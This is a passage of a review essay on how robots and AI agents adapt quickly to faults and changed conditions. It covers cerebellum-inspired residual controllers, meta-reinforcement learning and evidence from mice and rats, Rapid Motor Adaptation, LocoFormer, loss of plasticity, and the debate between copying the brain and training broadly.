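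| Controller | HalfCheetah: weak motors | HalfCheetah: damped joints | HalfCheetah: high friction | Humanoid: weak motors | Humanoid: damped joints | Humanoid: high friction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen policy | 3,612 | 5,093 | 11,958 | 8,168 | 10,108 | 11,099 |
| Policy trained with faults | 3,093 | 3,491 | 12,315 | 11,620 | 12,597 | 14,694 |
| Policy given a fault estimate | 7,548 | 8,810 | 11,738 | 5,754 | 7,790 | 9,265 |
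| Residual trained in advance | 3,898 | 5,441 | 12,977 | – | – | – |
| CMAC-style residual | 3,855 | 6,052 | 11,011 | – | – | – |
| Plain linear residual | 4,000 | 5,517 | 11,672 | 8,703 | 9,687 | 12,839 |
| Cerebellar residual | 7,239 | 7,502 | 19,517 | 13,981 | 15,282 | 19,825 |

Jayasinghe and colleagues report gains over the frozen policy of up to 66% on HalfCheetah and 53% on Humanoid. The 66% matches the increase in the sum of the three HalfCheetah rewards. The same calculation gives 67% for Humanoid, so it isn't clear where the 53% comes from. The results also vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 5,600 to 7,900 for the new controller on Humanoid.

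The policy with a fault estimate did better on two of the three HalfCheetah faults, but it had trained on the same kinds and severities of fault used to test it. On Humanoid, it did worse than the frozen policy. On Ant, the cerebellar controller gained only 20–24% over the frozen policy, and the CMAC-style learner did better than the cerebellar controller under high friction.

#### Taking parts away

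To find out which parts matter, the researchers removed them one at a time on HalfCheetah. With weak motors, the full controller's reward of 7,239 fell as follows:

| Part removed | Reward with weak motors |
| --- | --- |
| Random features | 6,935 |
| Fast and slow averages of the features | 6,216 |
| Microzones | 6,897 |
| Separate fast and slow weights | 7,100 |
| Adjustment based on reward | 5,843 |

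All of these differences are smaller than the full controller's standard deviation of 2,159, but averaging over 30 runs makes the comparison more precise than that suggests. The effect of removing the reward-based adjustment looks real, the effect of removing the averages is borderline, and the other three differences could easily be due to chance. With high friction, the controller did very slightly better without separate fast and slow weights.

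The plain linear residual scored only 4,000, which is odd because the cerebellar parts it lacked seem to matter little individually. It used the same recording, the same error signal and a limit on size. Perhaps the parts can substitute for each other, so that the controller fails only when several are missing. Differences in tuning could also explain the gap.

#### Severe faults and the recording

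Under some of the most severe faults, Ant and Humanoid did worse with the residual controller than without it. In the Humanoid tests, the researchers weakened or damped only the leg joints, because comparable faults in every joint made the robot collapse almost immediately with either controller.

The need for a recording is another limitation. Shifting the estimated stage of the stride by 10–15% did little harm under moderate faults but more under severe ones. Looking up the recording by elapsed time sometimes failed when a fault changed the robot's speed. A more basic problem is that the learner is designed to restore the healthy gait, when a robot with a weak leg might do better to limp. For a simulated arm reaching for a target, the researchers replaced the recording with the distance and direction to the target, which worked under moderate faults. The method therefore doesn't always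 require a recorded movement, but it does need an error that points towards the solution.

#### Making a correction permanent

If the corrections stay large, the fault is probably permanent. Jayasinghe and colleagues propose transferring the slow weights into the policy, which would free the residual controller to learn something new. There is evidence of a similar transfer in the brain, where a new gain of the vestibulo-ocular reflex starts in the cerebellum and moves to the brainstem.

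Their test was more modest. They let the learner settle, recorded its features and corrections, and fitted a fixed linear formula to them. They then replaced the learner with the formula, leaving the policy unchanged, and it worked about as well or better. But each formula covered a single fault at a single severity, and fitting one formula to several faults was unstable. A robot with several formulas would have to work out which fault it had before choosing one, which is a problem of context inference.

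### How much of it is cerebellar?

Later in 2026, the same group argued in *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) that success depends mainly on how much the residual controller is allowed to interfere, and less on how well it can learn. They now call the cerebellum an architectural motivation.

The new controller checks at each joint whether the learner's correction has the same direction as the policy's command. If the policy commands +0.5 at the knee and −0.2 at the hip, and the learner's correction is +0.1 at both, the knee gets the full correction. The hip gets only a fraction of it because the correction opposes the policy's command there. The controller also limits the size of the corrections, strengthens all of them when reward drops, and strengthens them further at joints with persistent errors.

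In the main experiment, a simulated four-legged Go1 robot ran for 5,000 steps, and the ground friction more than doubled at step 500. The researchers varied the number of random features and added the limits one by one. The table shows how many steps the robot took to recover half of the lost reward.

| Limits in place | 1,000 features | 2,500 features | 10,000 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
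| None | Over 4,500 | Over 4,500 | Over 4,500 |
| Size | 3,751 | 3,834 | 777 |
| Size and direction | 451 | 448 | 489 |
| Size, direction and reward | 400 | 409 | 448 |
| All, including joint-by-joint strength | 201 | 189 | 339 |

When size was the only limit, adding features helped a lot, which is an exception to the group's argument. In the other cases, the limits mattered far more than the number of features.

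The group also removed parts of the controller one at a time while the robot adapted to a 15% increase in mass. The full controller took 168 steps to recover half of the loss. It took 171 steps without its imitation of climbing fibres and 186 without separate fast and slow weights. A feedback term named after the inferior olive mattered somewhat more, as recovery took 273 steps without it. Recovery took 1,127 steps without the filter that picks out recent changes, and 3,367 without the directional limit. The filter comes from the earlier cerebellar design, so not all the borrowed parts were dispensable, but engineers also use similar filters for reasons unrelated to the cerebellum.

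The directional limit has no obvious counterpart in the cerebellum. People also seem to lack such a limit, since their recalibration can disrupt a strategy that works.

#### Against ordinary adaptive control

Jayasinghe and colleagues also tested two classical methods: model-reference adaptive control, which adjusts a controller until the robot behaves like a chosen model, and recursive least squares, which keeps re-estimating the robot's properties from recent data. On Go1 with extra mass, these methods took 2,929 and 2,553 steps, more than the frozen policy's 1,950. With weak motors, they recovered half of the loss sooner than the new controller but earned less total reward than even the frozen policy.

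The two classical methods did better on other robots. On Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot, recursive least squares recovered from higher friction in 354 steps, compared with 142 for the new controller and 2,800 for the frozen policy. On the humanoid H1, both classical methods earned more total reward than the new controller under higher friction, but by less than 2%.

The classical methods didn't have the new limits, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of the cerebellar learner from the effect of the limits. A fairer test would give an ordinary linear learner all the same limits. I expect it would do nearly as well on Go1, because the random features and the two sets of weights contributed little in the ablations, but there is no direct result.

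The directional limit relies on the policy's commands still being roughly right after the fault. When the motors became too weak, the robot failed with or without corrections. Evidence from real machines is limited. On a ViperX robot arm with weakened actuation, average recovery time across ten trials fell from 498 to 401 steps, with standard deviations of 244 and 186, so chance could explain the difference. A wheeled robot recovered much faster in its only trial, which the researchers treat as a feasibility check.

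### A cerebellar module inside a network

In *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning*, Voce, Giannakakis and Clopath (2026) attached a cerebellum-like module to a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one moment to the next. The module expands the network's activity and current input into 256 units, compresses the result and sends back a signal that shifts the network's next state.

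The experiments used memory tasks instead of robots. In one task, the network output whether the latest binary digit matched the one a given number of places earlier. In the other, it output whether the last few digits contained an odd number of ones. The tasks got harder each time the network exceeded 98% accuracy. For a fair comparison, the networks without a module were larger, so that they had about as many trainable weights as the networks with one.

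On the matching task, networks with the module reached the halfway level of difficulty in 217 rounds of training, compared with 443 for plain networks. On the odd-or-even task, they took 146 rounds, compared with 300. Networks with the module still learned faster than plain networks when the researchers froze the recurrent part after the easiest level and trained only the module and the output, but they ended at slightly lower levels of difficulty. Similarly, a residual controller working beside a frozen policy can make quick corrections, but the fixed policy limits what those corrections can achieve.

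Silencing the module after training lowered accuracy by 37 percentage points on the matching task and reduced it to near chance on the other. The trained networks therefore relied on the module, but the tasks do not require one, since plain networks also learned them. The matched comparison is better evidence, although it rests on only three runs per network. Expansion also seems to help, because a module with 64 units gave a smaller advantage than one with 256.

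The advantage shrank when Voce and colleagues used gated recurrent units, a more capable kind of network that learns when to keep and when to replace its memory. On the matching task, the gated network with a module learned slightly faster than the one without, but ended up performing slightly worse. The module may therefore partly make up for a weakness of simple recurrent networks. The module also learned by backpropagation, so it has the cerebellum's layout but not its local learning rule. These tasks don't allow a meaningful comparison with ordinary adaptive control, because they involve no machine to control.

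### An untested predictor

All of the robot controllers above learn commands or corrections to commands. *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, a November 2026 survey by Zhang and Deng, proposes copying a different function of the cerebellum, the forward model, in a predictor that runs beside the policy. Each movement would supply training data for the predictor a moment later.

While the predictor is slow, the robot could use it before acting. For example, if it predicts that an object will slip at the planned grip force, the robot could grip harder from the start. If the predictor were fast enough, the robot could use it during every movement, so that the policy acts on a forecast without waiting for the sensors. Many current world models, which predict how a scene will develop, are far too slow for this. Those that predict the future before acting take 0.3 to 1.2 seconds for each short sequence of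 actions, and the largest take up to 5 seconds.

Zhang and Deng therefore suggest a network that is shallow, wide and sparse. A shallow network is quick because it has few layers, which must run one after another, while the units within each layer can run at the same time. Width would make up for the lack of depth. With sparse activity, correcting one forecast would change few of the units used for other forecasts, so the robot could learn about a heavy load without disturbing what it knew about a light one.

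No experiment has tested the proposal, and nobody has yet compared such a predictor with a conventional disturbance observer. The 2026 residual controllers did not improve consistently beyond 2,500 features, which gives slight reason for caution about using a very wide network, although they were learning corrections rather than forecasts. Sparse activity also has a drawback that Albus described in 1975. If two loads activate entirely different units, the robot learns nothing about one from practising with the other. Zhang and Deng do not specify how much the units should overlap, or how deep and wide the network should be.

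## Artificial agents trained to adapt during use (2015 to 2026)

A residual controller adapts by changing its own weights while a frozen policy runs beside it. A policy can also adapt with all its weights frozen if it has been trained to use a record of its recent actions and what followed. Designers do this through meta-learning, training the policy on many varied tasks so that it learns new tasks of the same family quickly. Monkeys that form learning sets do something similar, and in 2018 researchers at DeepMind proposed that the prefrontal cortex works much like these agents.

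### Learning in memory

Designers usually start with a network that has a memory. In a recurrent network, the memory is the network's ongoing activity. In a transformer, it is the context, a stored list of recent inputs that the network uses at every step. The network receives its observations, its last action and the reward that followed. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights over thousands of episodes, each a different task from one family, and the designers clear the memory between episodes. To earn more reward, the network has to get better at identifying the current task.

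Suppose in every episode one of two levers pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and there is a 5% chance on each trial that they swap roles. The best strategy is to track the probability that the left lever is the good one. Each outcome multiplies or divides the odds by four (80% ÷ 20%), and the chance of a swap then pulls the probability slightly back towards 50%. In this example, the levers swap after trial 3.

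| Trial | Probability that left is better | Choice | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | Left | Reward |
| 2 | 77% | Left | Reward |
| 3 | 89% | Left | Reward |
| 4 | 92% | Left | Nothing |
| 5 | 72% | Left | Nothing |
| 6 | 41% | Right | Reward |
| 7 | 18% | Right | Reward |

One failure isn't enough to justify a switch, because a good lever fails one time in five, but two in a row are.

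A network can follow this strategy with fixed weights. For example, the activity of one unit could represent the logarithm of the odds. The activity would rise by 1.39 (the logarithm of four) after an outcome that favours the left lever and fall by 1.39 after one that favours the right, and a slight squashing would then pull it towards zero. The network would choose left whenever the activity was positive. Training has fixed the 1.39 and the squashing in the weights, so only the activity changes from trial to trial. Resetting the activity to zero would erase everything the network had learned in the episode.

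The training tasks determine what kind of learner the network becomes. If the levers had never swapped during training, the squashing would serve no purpose. It lets two failures in a row cancel any number of earlier rewards, whereas without it, cancelling 20 rewards would take 20 failures.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a network of 48 recurrent units on 20,000 episodes with two levers whose reward probabilities were independent. With its weights frozen, the network lost less reward to bad choices than two standard algorithms for such problems, but more than the theoretically optimal strategy would. When the researchers removed the reward from its inputs, the network did no better than chance.

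Another task had 11 levers and allowed only five choices. Nine levers gave a reward of 1, and one gave 5. The last gave between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount indicated which lever gave 5. The trained network chose this informative lever first, although its expected reward was the lowest, and then used its other four choices on the lever that gave 5.

The networks also learned assumptions in training that could make them do worse on other tasks. Networks trained on pairs of levers whose chances of reward always added up to 100% did worse on independent levers than networks trained on independent ones. They had presumably learned to treat a failure on one lever as evidence that the other was more likely to give a reward.

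The training method came from machine learning. Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues had trained recurrent networks similarly in 2001, using correct answers instead of rewards, and Yan Duan and colleagues proposed a nearly identical method in the same month as Wang's group. Neuroscience and psychology contributed mostly tests, including a version of Harlow's task.

### A theory of the prefrontal cortex

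*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) proposed that the brain learns at the same two levels. In this theory, dopamine signals reward prediction errors, which slowly adjust synapses in the prefrontal cortex and the deeper structures connected to it. Over many tasks, these changes turn the circuit into a learning system of its own, which learns within a single task mostly through its activity.

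Their simulated networks reproduced several findings from people and animals. On Behrens and colleagues' task, a network with frozen weights learned faster when the odds were volatile, and about 37% of its units tracked the volatility. Suppressing the two units that tracked it most closely slowed the network's learning. The algorithm that had trained the weights used a learning rate of 0.00005, orders of magnitude below the rates implied by the frozen network's choices.

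The theory also explains a puzzling dopamine result. Monkeys chose between a left and a right target by looking at one of them. Only one target earned juice, and the rewarded side occasionally swapped. Once a monkey had found that the reward for one target had changed, its dopamine cells also responded differently to the other target, before the monkey had tried it again. In the simulation, the expected reward comes from the same network that learned how the targets are linked, so the prediction errors also reflect that link.

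On Harlow's task, 14 of 50 trained networks learned to choose correctly from the second trial onwards, even with images they had never seen. Suitable tasks and plenty of training therefore did not reliably produce this kind of meta-learning. The published learning curve averages only the 14 successful networks.

The matches with behaviour are only moderate evidence for the theory, because a flexible network trained on a task and an experienced animal will both tend towards efficient behaviour, whatever is going on inside the animal. The theory's predictions about interventions are more informative. For example, disrupting dopamine while an animal first learns a task should prevent it from later making choices that reflect the task's structure. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes an extension in which the network also learns from imagined experience,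 generated by a learned model of the environment.

### The test in mice

If the theory is right, an animal needs synaptic changes to become good at a task, but can then adjust from trial to trial without them. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) tested this in part of the mouse's prefrontal cortex. Mice licked one of two spouts for water. The odds of a reward differed between the spouts and changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks of training, the mice's choices came to follow recent rewards more closely.

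The researchers gave some mice a protein that, when lit, blocks the strengthening of synapses but leaves existing connections intact. In five mice, they switched on the light for three seconds after every choice throughout 30 training sessions. These mice improved more slowly than five controls. Another five mice trained normally until they were experts, and blocking this strengthening on alternate days then had no detectable effect on their choices.

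The researchers also silenced the orbitofrontal cortex of expert mice on roughly one trial in eight. On those trials, the mice largely ignored recent rewards and fell back on a habitual preference for one side. Expert mice therefore needed activity in this area, but apparently not the kind of plasticity they had needed to become experts.

This is the best direct evidence for the theory, but it doesn't show that the running memory of rewards is held in the orbitofrontal cortex. The mice's use of past rewards largely recovered on the trials after the silencing. If the area's activity had been the only store, silencing it should have erased the memory, much like clearing a recurrent network's memory. Hattori and colleagues suggest that other areas help to maintain the values. Forms of plasticity that the protein does not block could also contribute to fast learning. The mice also practised only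 one task, whereas the theory is about learning to learn across many.

Xulu Sun, who found the lasting shift in monkeys' preparatory activity, has since studied how such learning changes brain activity in rats. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) had four rats forage in a maze with three patches, each with two reward ports. The chance of reward in a patch fell while a rat stayed there and recovered when it moved to another. The rats eventually began leaving the best patch for a quick visit to a poorer one, then going straight back, even when they had just received a reward at the poorer patch.

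Early in training, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex moved in opposite directions after a reward and after a missed one. Later, after either outcome, it moved towards the pattern that preceded leaving the patch, as expected if the rats now anticipated that the patch would run down. It also began to reset when a rat travelled to a new patch, before the rat found out whether there was a reward. The same outcome thus came to affect the circuit differently, as it should if the learning rule had changed. However, these are correlations in four animals, and the mutant mice that learned mazes without a neocortex show that fast learning about rewards doesn't always need this circuit.

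### Damaged robots

In 2015 Antoine Cully, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and colleagues developed a way for a six-legged robot to recover from damage without a recurrent network or changes to a network's weights. Before the robot walked, a computer used a simulation of the intact robot to find about 13,000 different gaits and predict the speed of each. When a leg broke, the robot tried the most promising gait, measured its real speed and revised the predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relied on the broken leg did badly, the robot also lowered its predictions for other gaits that relied on that leg. It usually took less than two minutes to find a gait that worked.

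Injured animals inspired the project, but the techniques came from evolutionary computing and statistics. The original robot had to return to a starting point between tests. In 2018 Konstantinos Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues removed this requirement, so a damaged robot could keep learning on the way to its destination.

In 2019, Anusha Nagabandi and colleagues trained a network to predict a robot's movements, choosing its starting weights so that a few updates on recent data would correct its predictions. A small legged robot used this method to adapt to a missing leg, slopes and errors in its estimate of its own position. The position errors were a change to the robot's sensing, which researchers test less often in such experiments than damage to the body. This method also came from machine learning.

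### Inferring the body and the ground

Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Ashish Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets a four-legged robot adjust to changes in the ground and its own condition within a fraction of a second. The robot has no camera, so it infers both from how its joints respond to its commands.

The training takes place in a simulator, in two stages:

1. Each simulated robot has its own payload, motor strength, ground friction and terrain. A small network compresses 17 numbers that describe these conditions into a code of eight. The walking policy receives this code and learns by reinforcement to walk well with it.
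2. A real robot can't measure most of the 17 numbers. A further network, the adaptation module, therefore learns to estimate the eight-number code from the last half-second of joint readings and commands. The simulator knows the correct code, so it can supply the answers.

On the real robot, both networks have frozen weights. The policy issues commands 100 times a second, and the adaptation module updates the code about ten times a second.

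The robot doesn't need to identify the exact cause of a problem, because different causes can require the same correction. Suppose a 12 kg robot pushes off with 144 newtons. About 118 newtons of this counters gravity, so the body accelerates upwards at about 2.2 metres per second squared. Adding a 2 kg payload would reduce the acceleration to about 0.5, and so would a loss of one-seventh of the motors' strength. In both cases, the robot should command one-sixth more force to restore the original acceleration, so the same code can represent both.

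The method worked on sand, mud and long grass. The robot also walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70% of attempts, although its training had not included stairs. It could still fall when rocks blocked several of its legs. Sudden drops could also make it fall, because it detected the ground only by stepping on it and so couldn't prepare for them.

The half-second record also limits what the robot can retain. If someone removes a payload, the code is out of date for about half a second, so any aftereffect should be just as brief. The robot cannot show savings, meaning faster adaptation when the payload returns an hour later, because the record no longer holds anything from the first exposure. Zhang and Deng add that a compressed code can adapt only to what it can represent.

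Rapid Motor Adaptation came from robotics and resembles older engineering methods that estimate a machine's properties from its behaviour. A Swiss group had used a similar two-stage scheme on another four-legged robot in 2020. In 2022 Haozhi Qi and colleagues applied Rapid Motor Adaptation to a robot hand. The hand learned in simulation to turn cylinders with its fingertips and could then turn many real objects of other shapes.

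The strongest recent result on changed bodies combines a much longer memory with more varied training. In 2025 Min Liu, Deepak Pathak and Ananye Agarwal trained a transformer called LocoFormer on a wide range of computer-generated robots. The same network then controlled legged and wheeled robots that were not in its training, even with added weight or failed motors. Its memory covers several attempts, and in extreme cases the robot fell at first but walked better on later attempts. The network's weights did not change, so the improvement must have come from its record of the falls.

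### Shuffled senses and unfamiliar games

In a 2021 experiment at Google, Yujin Tang and David Ha sent each of an agent's sensory signals to a separate copy of one small network. The copies had identical weights and no labels identifying their sensors, so each had to infer its role from how its signal changed over time and from the agent's last action. The agent then combined their outputs in a way that did not depend on their order. The copies' task resembled that of O'Regan and Noë's engineers, who had to work out what each lever did after someone scrambled a cable.

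When Tang and Ha shuffled the inputs to a simulated four-legged robot in the middle of a run, it recovered and kept walking. An ordinary network fails at this because each of its weights is tied to a particular input. Tang and Ha drew on experiments in sensory substitution, in which people learn to use one sense in place of another, and took the way of combining the signals from the transformer. Much of the agent's tolerance to shuffling is built into the design rather than learned. Shuffling also leaves every signal intact, so it doesn't test what happens when a sensor starts to measure something new.

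Later work on controlling many different robots has often supplied the missing labels. In 2024 Nico Bohlinger and colleagues trained one policy for 16 kinds of legged robot by giving the network a description of each joint. Zhang and Deng propose going further by tagging every joint and sensor with its role, such as "thumb" or "wrist", so that robots with different hands could share what they learn. Such tags should help a robot with a new body, but not one whose cables had been swapped without its designers knowing.

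In 2023, DeepMind tested how well broad training alone could prepare an agent, called Adaptive Agent (AdA), to adapt to new tasks. AdA is a transformer with a memory that spans several attempts at the same task. It trained in a simulated three-dimensional world whose rules, layouts and goals could combine into about 10⁴⁰ tasks, and the training program kept selecting tasks at the edge of AdA's ability. On new tasks that researchers had written by hand, AdA explored, worked out hidden rules and improved within a few minutes, about as quickly as people do.

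AdA adapted better with a larger network, a longer memory and more varied tasks. None of its main components came from neuroscience. Its new tasks were set in the same world as its training, so its success is little evidence of how it would handle different physics or a different body. DeepMind later moved towards agents built on its general-purpose Gemini models, including SIMA 2 in 2025, which can improve at unfamiliar video games by trial and error.

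### Policies gated by context

A 2026 proposal makes adaptation easier by reducing how much has to change. Capone, Falorsi and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Policy–Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation*, build a policy from several basic movement controllers. A short list of numbers, G, sets how strongly each one contributes:

command = G₁Y₁ + G₂Y₂ + … + GₖYₖ

expected reward = G₁φ₁ + G₂φ₂ + … + Gₖφₖ

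Each Y is the command from one basic controller, and each φ is a learned component of the expected future reward. The same G appears in both equations. When the goal changes, the agent can keep every Y and φ and change only G.

Suppose two controllers have G = (0.8, 0.2) and φ = (1, 3). The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If the outcome implies a value of 2.4, the error is +1. The update rule multiplies the error by φ and a learning rate of 0.1, then adds the result to G, which becomes (0.9, 0.5). The expected reward is now 2.4, matching the value implied by the outcome. The same update gives the second controller, which was linked to more reward, more influence on the movement, whereas an ordinary agent would need a separate update for its policy.

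Capone and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. After training on some directions, it could walk in directions between them without further learning and with only a small loss of accuracy. Changing the size of G also changed the robot's speed, although speed had not been a training goal. In another test, the agent used its rewards to adjust G while it was running. The new directions were blends of familiar ones, so the experiments don't show how the agent would cope with a broken leg or a goal unlike any in training.

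Unlike COIN, this agent does not calculate the probability of each possible context or create a new memory when none fits. Its method extends successor features, an older machine-learning technique for reusing what an agent knows when its rewards change. Capone and colleagues cite large neurons in the cortex that seem to multiply signals, but call the comparison an analogy.

In June, Capone, Falorsi and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence in the brain by analysing 12 recording sessions from the motor and premotor cortex of three monkeys (*Bilinear gating of motor primitives*). They measured what share of each neuron's spikes came in rapid bursts. In 69% to 95% of neurons, depending on the session, this share depended more strongly on the direction of the reach than the rate of single spikes did. The theory predicts this if a neuron bursts only when a signal about the goal coincides with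 a signal about the state of the body.

However, reach direction is a poor measure of the goal in these tasks, because the monkeys moved their hands towards the target, so a burst could equally reflect the movement itself. A visuomotor rotation would separate the goal from the movement, because the hand has to move in a different direction from the cursor. A simulated robot driven by bursting neurons learned to walk in four directions, but its best runs earned about twice as much reward in some directions as in others. The researchers did not compare the reward their method earned with the reward earned by rival adaptation methods.

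### Context, stored skills and weights

Many current robots use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. These models learn mostly by imitating demonstrations, and their weights are usually frozen during use. Zhang and Deng describe three ways a robot can still use new experience.

A robot can adapt fastest by using information in its context, such as a few demonstrations added by a person or a record of its own recent attempts. It can act on this information immediately, but a longer context takes more computation, and the robot loses any information that drops out of the context.

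An AI system that writes code can keep a skill for longer by saving a routine that worked, with a record of when it succeeded or failed, and reusing it later. Zhang and Deng report that such records have increased real robots' progress several-fold. But the system has to choose the right routine for the situation, which is again a problem of context inference.

Changing a model's weights can make an improvement lasting and fast to use. Developers can retrain a model on its own attempts and on human corrections. Some now collect data from a fleet of robots and send out an updated model within hours. Mixing in a small amount of old data during retraining prevents most forgetting. People still decide when to update a model and check whether the new version is better.

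Some robots now temporarily change the weights of their neural networks. RoboTTT updates special layers of its policy from 8,000 steps of recent history. Each time AdaJEPA makes a new plan, it adjusts the last layers of its predictive model once. Both then discard the changes. These methods can retain more detail than the eight-number code in Rapid Motor Adaptation, but like that code, they produce no savings (faster relearning) the next day.

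All three routes came from machine learning and robotics, though turning a deliberate routine into fast, automatic behaviour stored in a network's weights resembles the way people form habits. Zhang and Deng want robots to do this themselves, by practising their weakest skills and training successful routines into their weights. So far, only parts of such a system exist.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

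Updating the weights indefinitely causes a problem separate from forgetting. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported that standard networks gradually become worse at learning anything new. They trained a network to tell two kinds of image apart, then trained the same network on thousands of new pairs, one after another. With some settings, its accuracy was 89% on an early pair but 77% on the 2,000th, about the accuracy of a network with no hidden layers. The later pairs were no harder, so the drop must have come from changes in the network.

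Several things seem to go wrong in the network: some units stop responding to any input, others become redundant, and the weights grow so large that ordinary updates have little effect. The same thing happened to a simulated four-legged robot when researchers kept changing the friction of the ground. It adapted at first but eventually walked very badly. A robot that learns throughout its working life would face this kind of repeated change.

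Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a small fraction of the least useful units to random values. This keeps some of the network's units able to learn. The brain also keeps replacing some of its connections, but the method came from machine learning.

Agents that learn only in their memory do not lose their ability to learn during use, because their weights stay the same. Temporary weights may also prevent this loss, since the agent discards them before many changes build up. In both cases, the agent avoids the loss by giving up permanent learning.

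### Borrow from animals or train more broadly?

Mathis argues that AI design should draw more on animals, because most current systems stop learning once they are in use. Animal brains contain specialised regions that work together, and Mathis proposes building AI systems the same way, with separate expert networks for tasks such as recognising objects or tracking a body's posture. A supervising network would monitor them, freeze those that work reliably and retrain only those that begin to fail.

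The system would use prediction errors to choose what kind of change to make. After a single error, it should correct its current action, and after repeated errors, it should update its internal model. If neither is enough, it should build a new model, perhaps while offline. Current agents rarely distinguish these cases. Rapid Motor Adaptation, for instance, treats a patch of ice and a permanently weak motor the same way.

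Mathis also recommends replay, in which a network practises old examples along with new ones, as the hippocampus seems to do during sleep. Replay reduces forgetting, but it is doubtful that the idea came from neuroscience. Long-Ji Lin used it to train simulated agents in 1992, two years before the best-known report of replay in sleeping rats. Mathis says that another way to reduce forgetting, protecting the weights that matter most for old tasks, was not directly inspired by the brain.

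The opposing view is that fast adaptation will emerge from broad enough training, without copying the brain's design. In a 2019 essay, Sutton argued more generally that methods which exploit more computing power have repeatedly outperformed those built on researchers' ideas about how minds work. AdA and LocoFormer are good evidence for this view. They adapt quickly because they have a memory and were trained to adapt to a huge variety of situations.

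Zhang and Deng reply that scale can't be enough, since robots trained on more than a million demonstrations still fail at tasks a seven-year-old finds easy. But those robots learned to copy demonstrations, which does little to train them to work out what has changed and adjust, so their failures count more against broad imitation than against broad training in adaptation. Zhang and Deng also report that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that controls robots by writing code, outperforms every public robot policy on unfamiliar tasks without special training. Breadth evidently helps, though the model succeeds only about 22% of the time and takes tens of seconds to think, far too long to catch a slipping cup.

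So far, the evidence favours broad training for adapting to the kinds of change that designers can simulate. The case for borrowing from animals is stronger for learning that has to last, where current agents forget, lose the ability to learn or depend on people to update them. But nobody has yet shown that Mathis's specialised modules would solve these problems better than a single large network with the same data and computing power. One reason for caution is that the advantage of the cerebellum-like module Voce and colleagues tested shrank when they attached it to a better ordinary network.

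The two views may also be closer than they seem. Mathis accepts that an animal's fast learning depends on expectations that evolution and long experience have built up, which is a kind of broad training. Animals can also adapt poorly to changes that this training did not cover. Adult barn owls adjust much less to prisms if they never wore them when young, and people's automatic recalibration initially makes their errors worse when they guide a reach by looking in a mirror.
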